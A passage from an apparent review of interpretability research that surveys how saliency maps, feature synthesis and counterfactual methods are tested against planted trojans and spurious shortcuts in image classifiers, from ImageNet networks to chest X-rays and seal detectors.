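Researchers normally don't know whether a classifier uses a feature such as rulers, so they have no known answer to check an explanation against. They can create one by planting a trojan, which makes the classifier use a trigger feature they chose. They confirm that the trigger changes the classifier's answer on new images, then test whether an explanation method can find the trigger.

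Researchers who plant a trigger know that the classifier responds to it, but nobody has a list of the many other features the network learned from its ordinary training images. A method that returns one of those features instead of the trigger fails the test, even though the classifier may also use that feature.

### Trojans in an ImageNet classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 that classifies ImageNet photographs. They did this by giving a wrong label to a small share of training images that contained a trigger and training the network a little further. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

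| Type of trojan | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | Smiley face gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole photograph redrawn in a certain texture | Elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural object | An object that is already in the photograph | Fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style trojans work only on one class of photograph. A green star, for example, makes the classifier label a wallet as an orangutan but has no such effect on other objects.

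Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution tools, which produce saliency maps, on an easy version of the task, in which the tools only had to mark a patch trigger in plain view. They ran the tools on 100 photographs containing a trigger, with the ResNet50 and with a VGG19 that had the same patch trojans, and correlated each map with a mask of the patch's true position. For comparison, they did the same with an edge detector, which has no access to the network. Only sliding occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME and three others beat it on average, "but not by much", and the remaining ten did not.

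This measure is rather harsh. A 64-by-64-pixel patch covers about 8 per cent of a 224-by-224 picture. If the network recognised the smiley by its mouth, and a map marked exactly the quarter of the patch that contains the mouth, the correlation would be only 0.48. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that a map is wrong. But a good explanation should still score well above an edge detector, which marks outlines all over the photograph.

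The task also suits sliding occlusion unusually well, because a patch trigger is compact and changes the classifier's answer by itself. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to work poorly on small features, large features and sets of features. Occlusion gave zeros for the bird when either the beak or the wing was enough for the classifier to recognize it.

### Building the trigger from nothing

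A saliency map can mark only what is in the picture, so it is no help to someone who has no picture of the trigger. Feature synthesis methods don't need one, because they search for images that produce a given class. Casper and colleagues tested seven earlier methods and two of their own:

- TABOR, a method from security research for reconstructing triggers
- four versions of feature visualization, which maximise either the class score or hidden units linked to it, and build the image either from waves or with a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position
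- adversarial patches, which an optimiser adjusts pixel by pixel until they fool the classifier on many photographs
- feature-level adversaries, the patches that Casper, Nadeau and colleagues produced with an image generator in 2021
- a new version of those that retrains the generator itself, and SNAFUE, which looks for similar patches in real photographs.

For every trojan, 100 people saw ten images from one method and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 saw the images from all nine methods together, which made 1,000 participants in total. Guessing would give 12.5 per cent. The table averages the results over the four trojans of each type:

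| Method | Patch | Style | Natural object | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualization, hidden units, waves | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualization, class score, waves | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualization, hidden units, small network | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Feature visualization, class score, small network | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
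| Adversarial patches | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature-level adversaries | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Feature-level adversaries, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

Feature-level adversaries did best on average among the seven earlier methods. People did slightly better when shown the images from all nine methods, but the difference is within the margin of error.

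Experiments on constrained searches left open whether a constraint removes artefacts or merely makes them look sensible, and these results help answer that. Adversarial patches and feature-level adversaries both search for a patch that fools the classifier on many photographs. When the search could change pixels freely, 25 per cent of people recognised the planted object, and when it used an image generator, 80 per cent did. Since the trigger is known, we can tell that the generator's images were more often right as well as prettier. The advantage disappears for style trojans. The generator draws patches, and a patch can't easily show that the whole photograph has to look like elephant skin.

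Some rates were far below chance. With feature-level adversaries, 98 per cent of people chose the fork, but with the retrained generator only 1 per cent did. If people had been guessing, about 12 per cent would have chosen it, so the retrained generator's images must have looked more like one of the wrong answers. An image that people can easily name may therefore still support a false description claim.

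The multiple-choice format can also make a method look better than it is. TABOR's images were essentially noise, yet for one trojan 45 per cent of people chose the correct style, jellybeans. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise resembled jellybeans more than the other options. They also gave the test to the image-text model CLIP, hoping to replace the human participants, but it did worse than people.

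In a separate check, Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers to the collection of real image patches that SNAFUE searches. SNAFUE's ten best results included the true trigger in only two of the four cases.

### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on four new methods intended to beat the 49 per cent on the same 12 trojans. Yun and colleagues set a new record by refining the version of feature-level adversaries that uses a retrained generator. The competition's web page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, lists a method called FEUD second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth.

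The network also contained four secret trojans with natural objects as triggers. The teams had to name these without a list of options, which makes this part of the competition a better test of the description claim:

| Entry | Spoon gives "lawn mower" | Carrot gives "drum" | Chair gives "coho salmon" | Potted plant gives "punching bag" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
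| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

At least one of the wrong guesses, boxing gloves, is probably a feature the classifier uses. Photographs of punching bags often include gloves, so a network trained on ImageNet may well treat them as evidence for that class. Prototype Generation, a form of feature visualization, ran into the same difficulty. Maximising the class score tended to return strong features from ordinary training and obscure the trojan, so the researchers changed the objective.

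Both entries that found all four triggers compared the trojaned network with an ordinary one. TextCAVs uses CLIP to turn a word into a direction in the classifier's internal activations, then measures how strongly the class score responds to that direction. It lists the words to which the trojaned network responds more than the ordinary one does. It doesn't search over images. Yun and colleagues looked for classes that the trojaned network confused but the ordinary one did not.

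Someone who wants to know whether a cancer classifier uses rulers has no such comparison. They would need a second classifier that differs only in not using rulers, and they would already have to suspect the rulers to train one. The competition's best results are therefore good evidence that people can find features planted in a network, but much weaker evidence that they can find features it learned in its original training.

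Style trojans remained undiscovered in 2024. Casper and colleagues suggest this may be because current techniques cannot interpret styles or because people cannot recognise them.

### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

A fork that means "cicada" is an odd sort of flaw. Hospitals are more likely to encounter a classifier that has learned a shortcut, such as a tag on the X-ray that happens to go with one diagnosis. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted such shortcuts in classifiers for X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They used a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50. The planted signal $s$ was a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it went with a single class $j$. To check that a classifier had learned the shortcut, they computed

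$$P\big(\text{class}(x+s) = j \;\big|\; \text{class}(x) \neq j\big)$$

which is the chance that adding the signal to an image of another class moves it to class $j$. They counted a classifier as using the shortcut if this was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They then made saliency maps for images with the tag and measured how closely each map resembled a perfect one that marks only the tag. The resemblance is SSIM, the similarity index from the randomisation tests, where 1 means identical. A useful method should score high if the classifier uses the tag and low if it does not:

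| Method | Hands: tag used | Hands: not used | Knees: tag used | Knees: not used | Dogs: tag used | Dogs: not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the classifier relied on it, but they also marked it when the classifier ignored it. For dogs, the gradient map resembled the tag slightly more when the classifier did not use it. Guided Backpropagation did best on the classifiers with the shortcut, but it also raised the strongest false alarms. This fits the earlier finding that it tends to outline whatever stands out in a picture. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

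Most demonstrations of saliency maps omit this comparison. A map that highlights a hospital tag seems to show that the classifier is bad, but readers can't tell how much of the highlighting is due to the tag being conspicuous unless they also see the map for a classifier known to ignore the tag.

All of this assumes that someone has an image with the tag and looks at it. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps of both kinds of classifier on images without the tag, and concluded that these maps give no sign of the shortcut. A correct map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so this result is hardly evidence against the methods. A method that synthesises images could in principle produce the tag, but Adebayo and colleagues didn't test one.

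They did test TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user supplies as a set of example images. TCAV raised fewer false alarms, and it detected the tag and the stripes, but only when the user thought to test for them. It detected the blur poorly even when the user tested for it.

In a final experiment, 200 people rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. Some received an explicit warning about possible shortcuts, and others did not. The table gives the median ratings:

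| Explanation shown | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had a warning and used TCAV rejected the classifier with the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works if the user does not know about the shortcut. But even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated that classifier 3, compared with 4 from people who saw no explanation, and they did not rate the normal classifier lower. The explanations seem to have made people hesitate, which is of some use, but a hospital that relied on them would probably still have bought the classifier.

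*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure for unknown shortcuts, meant for every type of explanation. It argues that some methods may be able to detect these shortcuts. Users may not notice a difference that a measure detects, so this doesn't directly contradict the ratings.

### Birds with removable parts

Trojans and shortcuts add one known feature to images full of unknown ones. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, control the whole image instead. Their computer-drawn birds have five parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Each part comes in several shapes or colours, which gives

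$$4 \times 3 \times 4 \times 9 \times 6 = 2592$$

possible birds. They picked 50 of these as species and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images with varying backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. A human expert identified 97.4 per cent of the test birds correctly.

The dataset addresses the main weakness of deletion scores, which is that a classifier may respond to damage in the image instead of the lost evidence. Hesse and colleagues can render the same bird without its beak, leaving no hole or grey patch. They also included birds with missing parts in the training images, so the classifier has seen such birds before. If the score falls when the beak is removed, the classifier almost certainly used the beak.

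To test an explanation, they add up the importance it gives to the pixels of each part and compare the resulting ranking of the parts with the actual drops in score. They also check whether the parts marked as important are enough for the network to predict the same class, and whether removing those parts changes the prediction. They ran these tests on 24 combinations of network and explanation method, with networks including VGG16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

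Most methods were reasonably good at finding important parts but poor at ranking them, a weakness that Hesse and colleagues attribute to all the methods they examined. LIME found the important parts about as well as Integrated Gradients but was worse at estimating how much each one mattered. RISE and Grad-CAM missed more parts, perhaps because their maps are coarse and the parts are small. The methods' relative performance also changed from one network to another, so the best method for VGG16 may not be the best for a transformer.

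The test may partly explain the poor rankings. It measures a part's true importance by the drop in score when that part alone is removed, which fails for parts that can replace each other. Such parts are probably common here. With 50 species drawn at random, the wings and tail should together identify about 40 per cent of them, so a classifier could often do without the beak, the eyes or the feet. Hesse and colleagues accept that their ground truth assumes a simplified model in which each part counts separately. They reply that most explanations assume the same, since a heatmap has only one number for each place in the image.

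One of their tests concerns counterfactual visual explanations, an adversarial search that swaps pieces of the network's internal activations between pictures of two bird species. It chooses the swaps that push the first bird most strongly towards the second class. A sensible swap would exchange one beak for another. Even when the two birds had the same viewpoint and differed in only one part, the search made an average of 1.65 swaps between places that did not show the same part. When the birds differed in about four parts, the average was 2.75.

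Hesse and colleagues count these swaps as incorrect because people would find them meaningless. This is a judgement about plausibility, and a network that responds to purple anywhere on the bird might treat a purple eye patch and a purple neck alike. But if two birds differ only in their beaks, exchanging the beaks would turn one species into the other, so any swap between an eye and a neck is unnecessary and likely to be an artefact of the search.

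### Predicting what the network will do

People can also test an explanation of a network that has no planted features. If the explanation shows them what the network responds to, they should be able to predict the network's behaviour on photographs they have not seen.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could use example images to predict activations in Inception V1. Participants saw images that strongly activate one feature map, which is a group of units that respond to the same pattern in different places. They then chose which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. The example images were either feature visualizations or photographs from ImageNet.

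| Example images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 82% ± 4 |
| Photographs | 92% ± 2 |
| One feature visualization | 65% ± 5 |
| One photograph | 73% ± 4 |
| Chance | 50% |

In an experiment with ten people, participants did little better than chance without any examples. With photographs, they were also more confident and answered nearly four seconds faster. In another experiment, with 23 people, experts did no better than beginners, and feature maps that the researchers had picked for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than random ones.

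The 82 per cent result is evidence for feature visualization. The new images were ordinary photographs, so the synthetic pictures must have shown something that also matters in photographs, which is hard to reconcile with the view that feature visualizations contain only artefacts. But the task was easy because the two photographs were extreme cases. The example photographs also had an advantage over the synthetic pictures, because they shared lighting, backgrounds and whole objects with the test photographs. They may have helped people match pictures without showing which pattern the units detect.

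Simply looking up the photographs in a collection that activate a unit most worked better than the search. Feature visualization is still useful when the relevant photographs are missing, as with the trojans.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, did a similar test for whole classifiers and saliency maps, with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants first studied photographs, each shown with the classifier's answer and a map. They then predicted its answers on new photographs without maps, so a map could not give the answer away. Each group had about 30 people. One saw no maps, and another saw maps that marked whatever was visually striking, without reference to the classifier.

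There were three tasks with two possible answers each. One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. Another sorted leaves that beginners find hard to tell apart. The third task used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier got wrong. The table shows the average accuracy over three rounds:

| Maps during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
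|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Visually striking areas | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient × image | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Sliding occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points for huskies and wolves, but lowered it by 6 points on ImageNet, where no method helped much. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method overall, although Grad-CAM's average over the three tasks is slightly higher.

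For the husky classifier, the location of the evidence is almost the whole explanation, because the useful discovery is that it lies in the background rather than on the dog. On ImageNet, a map may well mark the right object without showing people what about it led to the wrong answer. Colin and colleagues found some support for this, as the maps tended to fail where people struggled to identify the marked features. The maps can therefore support a use claim about a region without helping with the description claim.

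They also found that none of the usual faithfulness scores predicted which maps would help people. An improved deletion score is therefore no evidence that anyone will understand the classifier better. The scores may still be right, because a map can be faithful but too complicated to learn from.

The husky result is more encouraging than that of Adebayo and colleagues, although both studies involve a classifier that relies on something irrelevant. This is probably partly because every photograph of a husky or wolf has a background, so every map could show the problem, whereas a hospital tag appears only on some images. The participants' tasks also differed, and it is easier to learn a pattern from repeated examples than to decide whether one strange heatmap is a reason to reject a classifier.

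Neither study included counterfactual images or optimised masks. Colin and colleagues mention another experiment, on a synthetic dataset with known biases, in which people tried to identify the features that biased a classifier. People given counterfactual or concept-based explanations did no better than people given no explanation.

### Are planted features too easy to find?

Success with trojans may not carry over to features that a network learns in ordinary training. Casper and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that planting a trojan tends to create a very strong association between trigger and class, and that finding trojans may be much easier than finding real faults.

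These results suggest that the form of a feature matters more than its strength, although there were only four trojans of each type. Natural-object triggers worked less than half the time, yet 80 per cent of people recognised them from feature-level adversaries. Style triggers worked at least 82 per cent of the time, but people did no better than chance at recognising them. The searches found compact objects and missed changes to the whole picture.

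A more serious problem is that the triggers are unrelated to their classes. Anyone can see that something is wrong if a search for "cicada" keeps producing forks, but when a search for "school bus" produces yellow, it is much harder to tell whether the classifier depends on yellow or the search has drawn part of a bus. Several of the successful methods even penalise patches that resemble the target class. This helps them find the planted features, but it would also hide features that a classifier normally uses, so these methods are poorly suited to testing whether a classifier depends on yellow to recognise a school bus.

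The searches were also given the class the trigger led to and, for trojans limited to one kind of photograph, the class it started from. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so someone without this information would have to consider 999,000 pairs of starting and target classes.

Casper and colleagues also tested SNAFUE on a ResNet-18 without trojans. Earlier researchers had found nine cases in which pasting one natural object into a photograph fools an ImageNet classifier. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine, mostly with features similar to those people had found by hand. This is good evidence that the method also works on features that nobody planted, but it supports only response claims.

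The same experiments suggest that the trojans are unusual. Casper and colleagues looked for natural patches that would make a network classify photographs of clothing as traffic-related classes, such as a suit as a fire engine. Only one of 1,000 patches worked on at least half of the photographs. The planted patch triggers also connect unrelated classes, but all of them worked on more than 90 per cent of photographs. An ordinary network may contain few associations this strong between unrelated classes, or SNAFUE may be unable to find them.

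A failure on planted features is more informative than a success. If a method cannot recover a strong trigger even when told the class, there is little reason to trust it to find weaker features without being told. This is especially true of features that cover the whole image, since the searches missed the style trojans and the saliency maps missed the blurred backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ordinary image classifiers rely on texture, so the methods failed on a type of feature that real classifiers use.

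## Checks on ordinary images and audits of working systems

People can test an explanation's predictions on photographs that played no part in the search. If a classifier needs yellow to recognise school buses, it should fail on school buses of other colours. If a bird feeder is enough for the answer "hummingbird", the classifier should give that answer for photographs of feeders without birds. One kind of prediction can hold without the other. For the bird classifier, the beak was enough for the answer but not necessary.

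### School buses in the wrong colours

In 2019, Wagner and colleagues tested a prediction about colour on VGG16. Their masks had kept the yellow of school buses but often lost the colour of minivans, and their gradient filter made it unlikely that the search had fabricated the yellow. They took whole photographs that VGG16 classified correctly and reordered the red, green and blue channels in two ways. Yellow is red and green with little blue, so one reordering turns a yellow bus magenta and the other turns it cyan, without moving the outlines.

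| Class | Photographs | Kept their class, RBG order | Kept their class, GRB order |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 42 | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Minivan | 21 | 71.4% | 95.2% |
| Redbone (a reddish dog) | 31 | 0% | 0% |
| Orange | 35 | 2.9% | 0% |
| Zebra | 47 | 100% | 100% |

On average, 8.3 per cent of the buses and 83.3 per cent of the minivans kept their class. The samples are small, but chance does not explain the gap. The lower minivan figure, 15 out of 21, is compatible with a true rate from about 50 to 86 per cent, while the higher bus figure, 4 out of 42, makes a true rate above 22 per cent unlikely.

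A more serious objection is that the swapped photographs are themselves unusual inputs, with strangely coloured skies, trees and faces. The minivan results weaken this objection, because most minivans kept their class even though their surroundings changed too. However, reordering the channels leaves white, grey and black unchanged. The swap therefore changed little except the background in the zebra photographs, and the same is true of the minivan photographs if many of the minivans were silver or white. A cleaner test would recolour only the bus, or use photographs of real school buses painted another colour.

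Even so, this is good evidence for the use claim that VGG16 needs roughly the right colours to recognise most school buses. It is weaker evidence for the description claim, because magenta and cyan are both so far from yellow that the test can't show whether the network needs a narrow band of orange-yellow or just yellow in general. The result isn't necessarily a fault in the network, since many people would hesitate to call a magenta bus a school bus.

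The comparison also tests the masks on only two classes. For 80 ImageNet classes, the swap changed at least three quarters of the correct answers. Testing whether someone could identify those 80 classes from the masks alone would show how reliably the masks reveal a dependence on colour.

### Pasting in natural objects

Patches from an adversarial search can also suggest a natural object to test. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) generated patches that made a ResNet50 classify bees as flies. The patches contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. When they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, the network went from 55 per cent confidence in "bee" to 97 per cent confidence in "fly". This suggests that the generated patches worked at least partly because of their visible circles.

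In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) did this for four pairs of classes, allowing up to ten natural patches for three of them. They report that one pair, an attempt to make traffic lights look like flies, did not produce the intended error. They showed only the six photographs out of 50 in which the pasted object had raised the wrong class's score most, so there is no overall success rate. The later trojan benchmark by Casper and colleagues describes such hand-designed tests as "simple proofs of concept".

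Casper and colleagues' own method, SNAFUE, gives a much better idea of how many suggestions fail. For each of 5,000 pairs of classes that the ResNet18 already tended to confuse, it selected 300 candidates from 265,457 natural patches and kept the ten that most increased the network's score for the wrong class. Only 6.9 per cent of the resulting 50,000 patches caused the intended error at least half the time. If we count only the best patch for each pair, the figure is about 19 per cent.

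About 93 per cent of the suggestions failed this standard, even after a selection that kept only one candidate in thirty. But the standard is strict. As a control, Casper and colleagues cut patches from photographs of the target class and selected them in the same way, and only 10.4 per cent passed. A small patch rarely overrides the main object, whatever it shows, so many of the failures are weak evidence that the network does not use the feature.

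The success rates may also be too high. SNAFUE chose the ten patches by their effect on 50 photographs of the original class. Unless the final test used different photographs, some patches will have passed partly because they happened to work well on those 50.

A patch that works can still be hard to describe. For the dog breeds redbone and vizsla, the successful patches shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and Casper and colleagues could not tell which of these mattered. The patches that made the classifier label hippopotamuses as Indian elephants showed African elephants, so the weakness they revealed was unsurprising.

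They also tried to automate the naming by having one model caption each patch and ChatGPT summarise the captions. This worked for patches of cats and of children. For a set of black and white birds that the network associated with killer whales, the summary mentioned birds but not their colours. If the effect depends on the black and white pattern, "birds" is a false description claim, and a reader who relied on it would wrongly expect a robin to work equally well.

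Some of these results could be tested on ordinary photographs. Pasted patches showing young children made the network classify tandem bicycles as tricycles, probably because children often appear with tricycles in the training data. Running the network on photographs of children riding tandems would show whether it makes the same mistake without a patch.

### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test on a large scale in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They define a spurious feature as something that often appears with a class without being part of it, and that the classifier has learned to associate with the class. They call it harmful if it is enough to make the classifier predict the class when the object itself is absent.

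They started from a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. Its score for a class is a sum of 2,048 contributions, one from each neuron in the last hidden layer. For each class $k$, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of data varies most, to regroup these contributions into components $\alpha_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant}$$

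They then made feature visualizations of the components, starting from a grey image. For one component of "hummingbird", the visualization showed a bird feeder but no bird.

For each class, a researcher looked at the ten components whose synthetic images got the highest class scores, the training photographs that most activated each component, and Grad-CAM heatmaps of those photographs. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person then removed doubtful cases, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues say that the components and training photographs would in principle be enough to identify the features, and that the synthetic images were most useful for judging whether a feature was harmful.

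To check the suggestions, they sorted the nine million OpenImages photographs by the size of the component and looked for ones that showed the feature but not the object. They collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. In their examples, ImageNet networks classified bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the networks still labelled these photographs "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

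Nobody had masked, pasted or recoloured anything in these photographs, so the objection about unusual inputs largely does not apply. However, we cannot use the collection to measure how often a feeder leads to the answer "hummingbird", because it includes only photographs for which at least two of four networks had already given that answer. It is also unclear how many of the other 222 features would have passed.

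Tests are fairer on networks that were not used in the selection. Neuhaus and colleagues measured how often a network scores a real test photograph of the class higher than a photograph with only the spurious feature. This fraction would be 1 for a perfect network.

| Network | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 trained to resist attacks (used in the selection) | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ViT-B (a vision transformer) | ImageNet | 0.850 |
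| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 |
| BEiT-L (a larger vision transformer) | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.921 |

The vision transformer trained only on ImageNet therefore ranked a picture without the object above a picture with it about 15 per cent of the time. Training on the larger ImageNet-21k helped, perhaps because that dataset has separate classes for some of the spurious features, such as bird feeders.

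Explanations of a robust classifier need not apply to ordinary ones, but many of these features carried over to networks without adversarial training. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the training data rather than the particular network. But they favoured pictures that fool several networks, so features that only one network had learned would be underrepresented.

### Markers on chest X-rays

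In 2020, many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They had often taken the positive and negative images from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained a DenseNet-121 in the same way to find out what such networks learn. It lost about half of its predictive performance on images from other hospitals.

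Saliency maps highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges, the diaphragm, the shoulders and the laterality markers, letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues also trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs, the markers and the image borders. They trained the generator without the classifier, so its edits support only a claim about how the two sets of images differ. The classifier did assign the edited images to the opposite class, but several features had changed at once, so this doesn't show which of them mattered.

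They therefore edited individual features by hand. In one pair of X-rays, one positive and one negative, they swapped the markers. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell to about 1/280 for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps raised the negative image's odds more, and none lowered the positive image's odds as much.

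The colour swap lacked this control. If the network were just responding to a damaged image, random patches should have had a similar effect. The control is imperfect because a marker is a bright letter on a dark background, and most random patches are not. Replacing the marker with a different bright symbol would test whether its style matters or only its contrast.

The maps had also suggested that the network uses the position of the shoulders, which sit higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners multiplied the odds of a positive classification by about 700, a larger increase than 996 of 1,000 random patches produced. These checks confirm that the network responds to markers and shoulder position. They are less informative about how often either one decides the diagnosis, because the figures come from single examples and even a millionfold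 increase from odds of one in a billion leaves the predicted probability below one in a thousand.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the network's performance comes from signs of disease. They argue that half of the performance was lost at other hospitals, and that some of the rest probably also comes from shortcuts, because features such as the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam can be recognised at any hospital. They also ruled out some other explanations for the loss, since simpler models did no better and the loss remained when they counted only images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The conclusion is plausible, but they inferred the share that comes from signs of disease and did not measure it.

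### Skin and tissue images

Shortcuts in medical images can be harder to see than a letter on an X-ray. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues had dermatologists help interpret counterfactual images for classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI about a classifier that had wrongly linked melanoma to hairy skin.

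A doctor's expertise can turn a vague difference between two pictures into something testable. If a classifier responds to hair, its score should change between photographs of the same mole taken before and after shaving the skin around it. The test is still needed because a dermatologist judging a counterfactual image is judging a picture that a generator helped to make. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) similarly presents its visual explanations as a way for a team of experts to form hypotheses.

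Some checks test whether edited images also change the predictions of other classifiers. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* describes images of colorectal tumour tissue edited to change a classifier's prediction of microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some tumours. As the edits became stronger, the predictions of three other classifiers, each built on a different large pretrained model, shifted in the intended direction.

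As in Bender and Morik's two-network test, this agreement makes it unlikely that the result comes from a quirk of one network. But the other classifiers had learned from tiles of the same tissue collection, so all of them could have picked up the same shortcut in the data. The result therefore supports the data claim more than the use claim.

### Seals and black ice

Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025), in *On Thin Ice*, audited a network that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay in Alaska. The network is an object detector, which draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence, but the same explanation methods apply. The brightest point in the heatmaps from LayerCAM, one of these methods, lay on a seal for 125 of 132 seals. The count was 122 with LIME and 92 with HiResCAM.

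To test whether the network needed the highlighted parts, Zhou and colleagues searched for the smallest set of superpixels whose alteration made the network miss the seal:

| Alteration | Average fall in confidence | Seals no longer detected |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.97 | 97.3% |
| Noise | 0.87 | 80.0% |
| Blur | 0.27 | 21.3% |

They conclude that the network relies on the contours of the seal's body and not on its surroundings. The evidence that it relies on contours is mixed. Most seals remained detectable after blurring, which softens contours but leaves a dark patch of about the right size. A network that detected dark patches on ice would behave in much the same way.

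The evidence that the network ignores the surroundings is even weaker, because the search altered only superpixels in or near the seal's box. A network that needed both a seal and the ice around it would also miss the seal once it was obscured. A mask or noise can also disrupt a network regardless of what it covers, as black patches apparently did in the breast MRI study, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Placing the same seals on a different background would better test whether the surroundings matter.

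The network's errors on ordinary photographs are more revealing. Its false alarms were mainly dark shapes at the edge of the picture or in the water, and patches of black ice. The exceptions were one seal that the human annotators had missed and one pair of seals that the network merged. The heatmaps highlighted the ice, but the misplaced box already showed that the network had taken ice for a seal. The heatmaps added little beyond showing no sign of another cause nearby.

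Zhou and colleagues recommend more training pictures of black ice. One could also test the explanation by collecting new photographs of black ice without seals and comparing the number of false alarms with the number for equally large patches of pale ice. If dark patches are the problem, black ice should produce many more false alarms.

### How much a confirmed feature explains

A feature can pass every check and still play a small part in most decisions. A bird feeder is visible in about 15 per cent of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one in another 15 per cent. Even a network that needed the feeder whenever it was there would have to recognise hummingbirds by something else in the remaining 70 per cent or so. The colours of the school bus play a part in most decisions, since changing them altered more than nine out of ten correct answers.

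Neuhaus and colleagues also have a more direct way to measure a feature's share. Their correction, SpuFix, removes whatever the spurious components $S_k$ add to a class score:

$$f_k^{\text{new}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\big(\alpha_l(x),\, 0\big)$$

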